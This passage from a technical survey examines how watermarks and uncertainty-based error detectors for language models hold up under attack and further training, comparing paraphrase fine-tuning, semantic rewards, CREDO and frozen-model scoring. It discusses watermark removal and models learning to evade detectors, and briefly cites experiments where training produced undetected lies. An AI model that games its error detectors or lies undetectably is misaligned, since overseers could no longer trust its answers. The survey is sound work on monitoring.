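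*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these demanding assumptions hold in practice. After a text had been changed hundreds of times, other language models could still tell in every test which of two originals it came from, so the changes had not led to a representative range of answers. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, of only 77%. Attacks removed the watermark in 26% of attempts on average, or about 10% counting only the removals where people confirmed that the quality was unchanged.

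These results limit how far the theorem applies to current practice, but they don't refute it. A text can lose its watermark and still resemble its original, so being able to recognize the original doesn't prove that the watermark is safe. The judges in the tests date from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found an exact limit for one family of watermarks, which hide a coded sequence of symbols in the output. If the code has $q$ possible symbols, no such watermark can reliably survive independent changes to more than a fraction

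$$1 - \frac{1}{q}$$

of them. That is half for a code of zeros and ones and three quarters for a code with four symbols. A randomly chosen symbol matches the original with probability $1/q$, so at this rate of change the sequence can be completely random. A detector that still recognized it would also have to flag random sequences. Francati and colleagues construct codes that work at any lower rate, so the limit is tight.

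Other recent work offers narrower guarantees. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness by how close the changed text stays to the original. This makes its watermark weak in Zhang and colleagues' sense, so their impossibility result does not apply to it. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) proposes a scheme for open models in which an attacker would face problems that theory suggests are computationally hard.

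The impossibility result for watermarks applies only partly to error detectors. A text can lose its watermark without getting worse, because the watermark is unrelated to quality. A model's uncertainty, by contrast, is related to whether it is right, at least after pretraining. But if a reward scores confident and hesitant errors the same, a model can switch between them without losing reward, much as an attacker can replace one good essay with another.

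### Training that makes text easier to detect

Models can also be trained to write text that a detector more easily recognizes as machine-written, as Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, and the researchers scored each one with the detector and a measure of quality. They used the answers with the highest and lowest combined scores as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO.

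For essays by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.993. At a threshold that flags 1% of human-written essays, the detector caught 84.5% of the model's essays, up from 10.5%. The essays' quality score, assigned by another language model, also rose from 6.77 to 7.19 on a nine-point scale.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. Using the detector's score alone improved detection but lowered quality, while using the quality score alone improved quality but did not reliably improve detection. Combining them achieved at least 95% of the gain in detection and still raised quality above its starting level.

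So including a detector in the reward doesn't by itself ruin its signal. The effect depends on which outputs the reward favours. However, Saito and colleagues had an easier task than someone who wants to strengthen an error detector. All of their model's text is machine-written, so training could push every answer's detector score in the same direction. An error detector has to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones, and training can't achieve that unless the reward includes information about which answers are wrong.

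The gains were also largely specific to the detector used in training. Training models with a detector called MAGE raised MAGE's AUROC by 1.0 points on average, but training them with the OpenAI Detector lowered it by 0.7.

### How close the analogy is

The cases differ on five points that affect how well a detector holds up:

| | Spam and malware | Watermark removal | Saito and colleagues' training | Training a model with errors to detect |
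|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adapts? | People trying to get through | A person who wants unmarked text | A training process that favours detection | A training process without intent |
| Is the detector visible? | Partly, through its decisions | Often not, if the key is secret | Yes, through the reward | Only if its score is in the reward |
| What must the change preserve? | The sales message or harmful function | The quality of the text | The task score | The rest of the reward |
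| What does a change cost? | Effort and sometimes usefulness | Effort and often quality | Under 12 hours of computing | Any lost reward and any KL penalty |
| Does the detector change? | Yes, repeatedly | Not for text already published | No | It can after each model release |

The last row favours error detectors. A spammer can respond to every new filter, and in one of Dalvi and colleagues' repeated games the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. A released model's weights stay fixed until the next version, so someone with labelled answers can set a new threshold after training without the model adapting to it. The detector can therefore move last, whereas Jury in Hardt and colleagues' game has to move first. But a new threshold helps little if the detector's scores no longer rank wrong answers above correct ones.

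A spammer also knows which messages are spam and changes only those, whereas rewarding a model for certainty changes its right and wrong answers alike. Penalizing it for flagged answers is closer to the spam case if most of those answers are wrong.

The value of secrecy differs too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that theories of strategic classification usually assume everyone knows the rule. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is fragile because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. A detector left out of the reward gives the model no decisions to learn from during training, so the model can't adapt to that detector's particular mistakes, although training can still sharpen the model's output probabilities.

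The largest difference is that a model can avoid an alarm by giving the right answer, which a correctness reward also favours, whereas a spammer who gives up the sales message has nothing left to gain. In the example with a threshold of 50 and a cost of 0.2 per point, suppose that gaining points makes a case genuinely better, as studying does for an exam. Cases that start between 40 and 50 still move up to the threshold, but now they deserve acceptance, so the rule makes no errors. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) shows that a threshold learned imperfectly from data can then also be free of errors, provided it is stricter than the correct threshold by no more than people can improve.

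Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that, under certain conditions, a rule based on the causes of an outcome makes no errors once people have adapted enough, while a rule based only on correlates encourages people to game it. Their experiments use only synthetic data. A logit-based detector lacks this protection, because a high probability doesn't make an answer true.

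But a rule based on a symptom can still encourage real improvement, as Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show with a simple example. A cause $X$ determines true quality $Y$, apart from some noise, and $Y$ in turn determines a symptom $Z$. The rule rewards only $Z$. A person can change $X$ by $a_X$ and $Z$ by $a_Z$, at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(C_{11}a_X^2 + 2C_{12}a_Xa_Z + C_{22}a_Z^2\bigr), \qquad C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1$$

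If each unit of $Z$ earns one unit of reward, the best response is $a_X = -C_{12}$ and $a_Z = C_{11}$, and true quality rises by $-C_{12}$. With $C_{12} = 0$, the person changes only the symptom. With $C_{12} = -0.5$ and $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1.12$, changing both together takes less effort, so quality rises by 0.5 and the symptom by 1.12. The improvement in quality is real but smaller than the change in the symptom.

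Knowing the answer lowers the entropy of a language model's output. Training on questions the model can learn to answer may therefore increase its knowledge and lower its entropy, but training on questions it can't learn to answer can change only the entropy. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments produced both honesty and undetected lies.

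## Experiments that train models to keep their uncertainty informative

Saito and colleagues made text easier to recognize as machine-written by shifting every detector score in the same direction. Training that helps an error detector must instead separate the scores of right and wrong answers. In 2026, several groups tried to do this, either by changing how much a model's sampled answers vary or by giving the model a separate confidence score.

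### Training on paraphrases

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, began by examining errors that semantic entropy misses. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions about Wikipedia articles, taken from the SQuAD dataset, ten times each. For about 12% of the model's errors, all ten answers were identical.

Their remedy starts with supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases. A language model rewrites the correct answer to each question in several ways, and the model being trained learns from each version as a separate example. If nine versions are equally frequent, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives each the same probability, so the entropy is ln 9, or about 2.20 nats. Training on a single reference answer would instead push the entropy towards zero. An optional second stage uses DPO to train the model to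 prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of near-identical ones.

Every training answer has the correct meaning, so this training never directly rewards variety among wrong answers. Li and colleagues count on a side effect. A model that knows the answer can reword it, while a model that doesn't may name something else when it tries to vary its wording. These are the averages over three models and three question sets:

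| Training | AUROC, semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Supervised, one answer per question | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| Supervised, with paraphrases | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| DPO, with paraphrases | 0.746 | 41.0% |
| Both paraphrase stages | 0.761 | 38.5% |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning accounts for about half of the largest gain, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that it often helps sampling detectors. The two paraphrase stages together lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 5 to 8 points. DPO alone looks like the better trade-off, since it preserved accuracy and raised AUROC by 0.034.

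Li and colleagues also report that on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the share of errors missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% after supervised training with paraphrases, at a threshold that flags 20% of right answers. The 19.0% figure is hard to reconcile with their AUROC results, because a detector that catches 81% of errors at that false-alarm rate would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.80. For this training on NQ-Open, they report at most 0.740 in the main test and 0.774 at a higher sampling temperature.

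### Revealed or manufactured doubt

One of their examples is a question about the colour of the Denver Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, which was white. Before training, the model answered "Orange" nine times out of nine. Afterwards, its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white, but never orange. Semantic entropy can now detect the error. But if training had merely revealed doubt that the model already had, orange should still have been a common answer, so the new answers look like a product of the training.

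Varied answers can still be informative about a model's uncertainty. When asked what to electrolyse to get oxygen and hydrogen, the same kind of model answered "Water" nine times before training and gave nine rewordings afterwards, all of which still referred to water. The training pushes the model to vary its answers, which changes the meaning of poorly supported answers but not well-supported ones.

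Li and colleagues used the trained models' semantic entropy to predict the original models' errors. It was informative, with an average AUROC of 0.692, but less so than the original models' own entropy, which averaged 0.712. Qwen was the only model to improve on all three question sets. Much of the gain in the table must therefore come from training having changed the answers themselves.

Sampling at a higher temperature would also add variety. The best trained model beat the original in all 18 comparisons at higher temperatures, by 0.002 to 0.164. Li and colleagues picked the best version separately for each comparison, which favors the method, but added randomness is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

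Variety among sampled answers can also cause false alarms when a question has more than one acceptable answer. When asked for one reason South Carolina gave for seceding, a model answered "Preservation of slavery" in some samples and "States' rights" in others. The entropy was high even though the model's main answer was correct.

### Rewarding agreement only on right answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, use an answer key to decide when agreement deserves a reward. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, samples eight answers per question during GRPO. Answer $j$ earns

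$$R_j = o_j + \lambda\bigl[\,o_j a_j + (1-o_j)(1-a_j)\,\bigr]$$

where $o_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $a_j$ is the share of the other seven answers with the same meaning. A right answer earns more when the others agree with it, and a wrong one earns more when they don't. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose seven samples give the same wrong answer and an eighth gives a different wrong answer. A plain correctness reward gives all eight zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A majority-voting reward gives each of the seven an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth −2.65, which strengthens the common error. With $\lambda = 1$, Yu and colleagues' reward reverses both signs but keeps the magnitudes.

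It can't do this when all eight samples give the same wrong answer, because they again earn equal rewards. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99, all eight will match 92% of the time. The reward therefore works slowest on the most confident errors.

Late in training, when $\lambda = 1.2$, the formula can also reward a wrong answer more than a right one on hard questions. A wrong answer that no other sample gives receives a reward of 1.2, while an equally rare right answer receives only 1.0. This may be one reason Llama reached only 27.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 30.8% under the correctness reward alone.

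Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on that set and three others. The averages over all four sets, with confidence calculated from semantic entropy, are:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correctness reward | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic reward added | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.834 |
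| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness reward | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic reward added | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | Correctness reward | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral-7B | Semantic reward added | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.805 |

The table also compares semantic entropy before and after GRPO, which none of the controlled comparisons did. Training with the correctness reward changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by between −0.005 and +0.020, so it did little harm. These models made one pass through the training questions and gave short answers without reasoning. Longer training on reasoning could have a different effect.

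Adding the semantic reward raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 over the original models and lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with the correctness reward. The AUROC gains extended to questions unlike those in training. A model isn't given the correct answer to a new question, so it must have learned to vary its answers in response to some internal sign of doubt. This is better evidence of revealed uncertainty than the Broncos example.

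The test favours detectors that measure agreement. It counts a question as correctly answered only if at least half of the 16 sampled answers are correct, so a question that gets 16 different answers always counts as wrong. A user who reads a single answer might find the detector less accurate.

Yu and colleagues also tried the agreement term without the correctness reward. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples. Its AUROC varied between 0.84 and 0.99 over the same period, so a model can have a high AUROC even when almost all its answers are wrong.

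### Reading confidence from two reserved tokens

CREDO leaves the answers alone and trains a separate confidence score. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, have Qwen3-8B write a solution, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and finally one of two new tokens that stand for high and low confidence. The score uses the logits of both tokens:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_L}}$$

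This resembles Xie and colleagues' Yes/No score. Training still rewards the solution for correctness, but a separate loss, $(c-t)^2$, moves the confidence $c$ towards a target $t$. The target is the average of the outcome (1 if the solution is correct, 0 if not) and the share of right answers among the eight samples for that question.

DCPO has the same target but uses absolute error. In the earlier example of a model that is right 60% of the time, absolute error is lowest when the model states 0.8, whereas squared error is lowest at the average target of 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy.

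The target makes the model too cautious if the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. For a question the model gets right half the time, Fan and colleagues' formula sets a target confidence of only 0.725 for an answer that has a 90% chance of being right.

The score also gives training a more direct signal than a written number does. When a model writes "0.9", it has sampled that number, and a reward shows only how well the number scored. The derivative of the CREDO loss with respect to the difference between the two logits is exactly

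$$2(c-t)\,c(1-c)$$

so each example shows which way to move the score and by how much. However, the factor $c(1-c)$ makes corrections tiny when the model is almost certain. With a target of 0.2, the derivative is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and only 0.0016 at 0.999.

Fan and colleagues trained separate models on maths and code, with three runs each. For the middle rows below, they calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible digits instead of using the number it wrote.

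| Method | Maths: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Code: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, written number | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| GRPO, digit probabilities | 70.6% | 0.192 | 0.864 | 58.1% | 0.155 | 0.833 |
| DCPO, digit probabilities | 72.2% | 0.188 | 0.858 | 57.6% | 0.152 | 0.849 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

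The first two rows come from the same models. Reading the digit probabilities raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.09 without further training, so the output distribution held more information than the written number. On code, CREDO ranked answers no better than DCPO did when its digit probabilities were read, but CREDO was better calibrated.

CREDO also gives an operator finer control. On maths it had 372 usable thresholds, while the GRPO models had 21 because their written numbers cluster on a few values. When the models answered only the half of the maths questions they were most confident about, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time and GRPO 92.7%.

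The calibration loss did not reduce accuracy, but the gain in accuracy may depend on the loss's weight. Fan and colleagues used a weight of 0.03. In single runs with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, maths accuracy was between 70.8% and 71.6%, close to that of plain GRPO. Calibration error stayed between 0.089 and 0.123, so the improvement in calibration was much less sensitive to the weight.

Fan and colleagues came close with a simpler design. They trained an ordinary GRPO model and attached a small separate output that learned to predict whether the answers were correct but didn't affect how the model learned to answer. On maths, its AUROC was 0.902 and its calibration error 0.106. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without changing the model's own training.

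CREDO penalizes certainty about a wrong answer, but only on the two reserved tokens. The loss doesn't link the solution's token entropy to accuracy, so an entropy detector applied to the solution may not work any better.

### A reference distribution that goes out of date

The Calibrated Entropy Score, the detector that Villani and colleagues built, leaves the model unchanged and compares each new answer with a record of normal behaviour. They collect the token entropies from a model's correct answers and calculate $F(z)$, the share of those entropies that are at or below $z$. An answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and highest entropy $h_{\max}$ scores

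$$\sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose, for example, that the reference entropies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 nat. An answer with a mean entropy of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.9 scores 0.73. If further training halves every entropy, the same answer scores 0.37 against the old reference, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags it. A reference built from the new model's answers would run from 0 to 0.5 nats and restore the score to 0.73.

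Villani and colleagues prove that if the reference $F$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every point, the score is off by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. An error of 0.02 could therefore shift the score by up to 0.2. Training that changes the entropies makes the old reference wrong by an unknown amount, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the new model.

Rebuilding the reference takes little work. Villani and colleagues also tested a version that uses all of a model's answers, without checking which are right. For Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was within 0.002 of the labelled version's on each of eight question sets.

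But a new reference mainly restores the scale. On the same two models, the score's average AUROC was only about 0.005 higher than length-normalized entropy's, and that comparison used the same answers used to build the reference. If training has made the entropies of right and wrong answers overlap more, rebuilding the reference can't separate them again.

### Scoring the text with another model

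Another option is to leave the trained model's probabilities aside and ask how likely its text is under a frozen copy from before the later training. *BaseCal* (2026) averages the probabilities that the base model gives to the tokens the trained model wrote:

$$c_b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The argument for this is that base models are well calibrated. *SupportCal* (2026) again found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions, this time on medical exam questions. It uses base models to choose a temperature for the post-trained model, which can correct the scale of its confidence scores but does little to improve their ranking.

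The frozen copy measures how probable the text is under an older model, not how certain the new model is. If the new model has learned a fact since the copy was made, the copy may give the right answer a low probability and raise a false alarm. If both models learned the same misconception in pretraining, the copy will give the error a high probability. The average can also hide a single doubtful name, since nine tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average 0.86.

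Long reasoning makes the frozen copy less useful. Yaldiz and colleagues found that models usually follow the reasoning in their context, so a copy that reads the new model's reasoning may assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having a different model read the answer and treating it as suspect if that model assigns it low probability. This could expose errors specific to the first model. It helps less with mistakes that are common in both models' training text, and a weaker second model may assign low probability to correct answers.

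### Detectors kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommended keeping one detector out of training. Yu and colleagues tested their models' answers with four detectors that were not used in the reward. The models trained with the semantic reward did better than both the original and the correctness-trained models in 23 of 24 comparisons of calibration error and AUROC, so the improvement was not specific to semantic entropy.

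However, all four detectors compare sampled answers, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer would get past all of them. A probe or a check against documents would be a more independent test. Developers also need to be careful with the results, because repeatedly choosing the model version with the fewest alarms puts the detector back into the selection process, even though it is never part of the reward.

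### Testing every checkpoint

Developers can test a detector on each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Tracking accuracy alone can miss a decline in the detector's performance. In the GRPO runs in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), accuracy kept improving while the AUROC of a score based on the answer's probability steadily fell. The paper attributes the fall to sharpening on easy examples, which makes both right and wrong answers look more certain. The controlled comparisons found only small average changes, but this result is a reason to test each new run instead of relying on those averages.

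AUROC also needs to be reported alongside other measures. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, AUROC hardly changed while errors among the most confident answers became more common. Yu and colleagues' failed run had a high AUROC but almost no right answers. A useful record for each checkpoint would therefore include accuracy, the number of refusals and the number of unflagged errors per question asked.

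These tests need enough labelled answers. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.034, which is larger than Qwen3-8B's drop of 0.027 on maths after GRPO. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.011. Using the same questions at every checkpoint also reduces noise when comparing them.

If the tests show that only the scale of the model's confidence has shifted, the problem is easy to fix by recalibration. *BAS* (2026) fitted an increasing curve from confidence to accuracy for five models on SimpleQA, which reduced calibration error from 60–90% to low single digits. A fairly small set of labelled answers was enough for most of the gain, but the curve may be wrong for users whose questions differ from those in the set.

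### Checking claims against outside evidence

Checking a claim against documents doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it can catch high-confidence errors as easily as low-confidence ones. But Li and colleagues note that such checks depend heavily on the quality of the retrieved documents. Villani and colleagues add that these checks cause delay and fail where the documents don't cover the claim.

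An operator may save money by looking up only the model's low-confidence answers, as in Xie and colleagues' system. The lookups then miss the same confident errors that the detector misses. Also checking a random sample of confident answers would show whether these errors are becoming more common. If 5% of confident answers are wrong, checking 200 of them should find about 10 errors. If later training raises the rate to 15%, the same check should find about 30, even if the detector flags no more answers than before.
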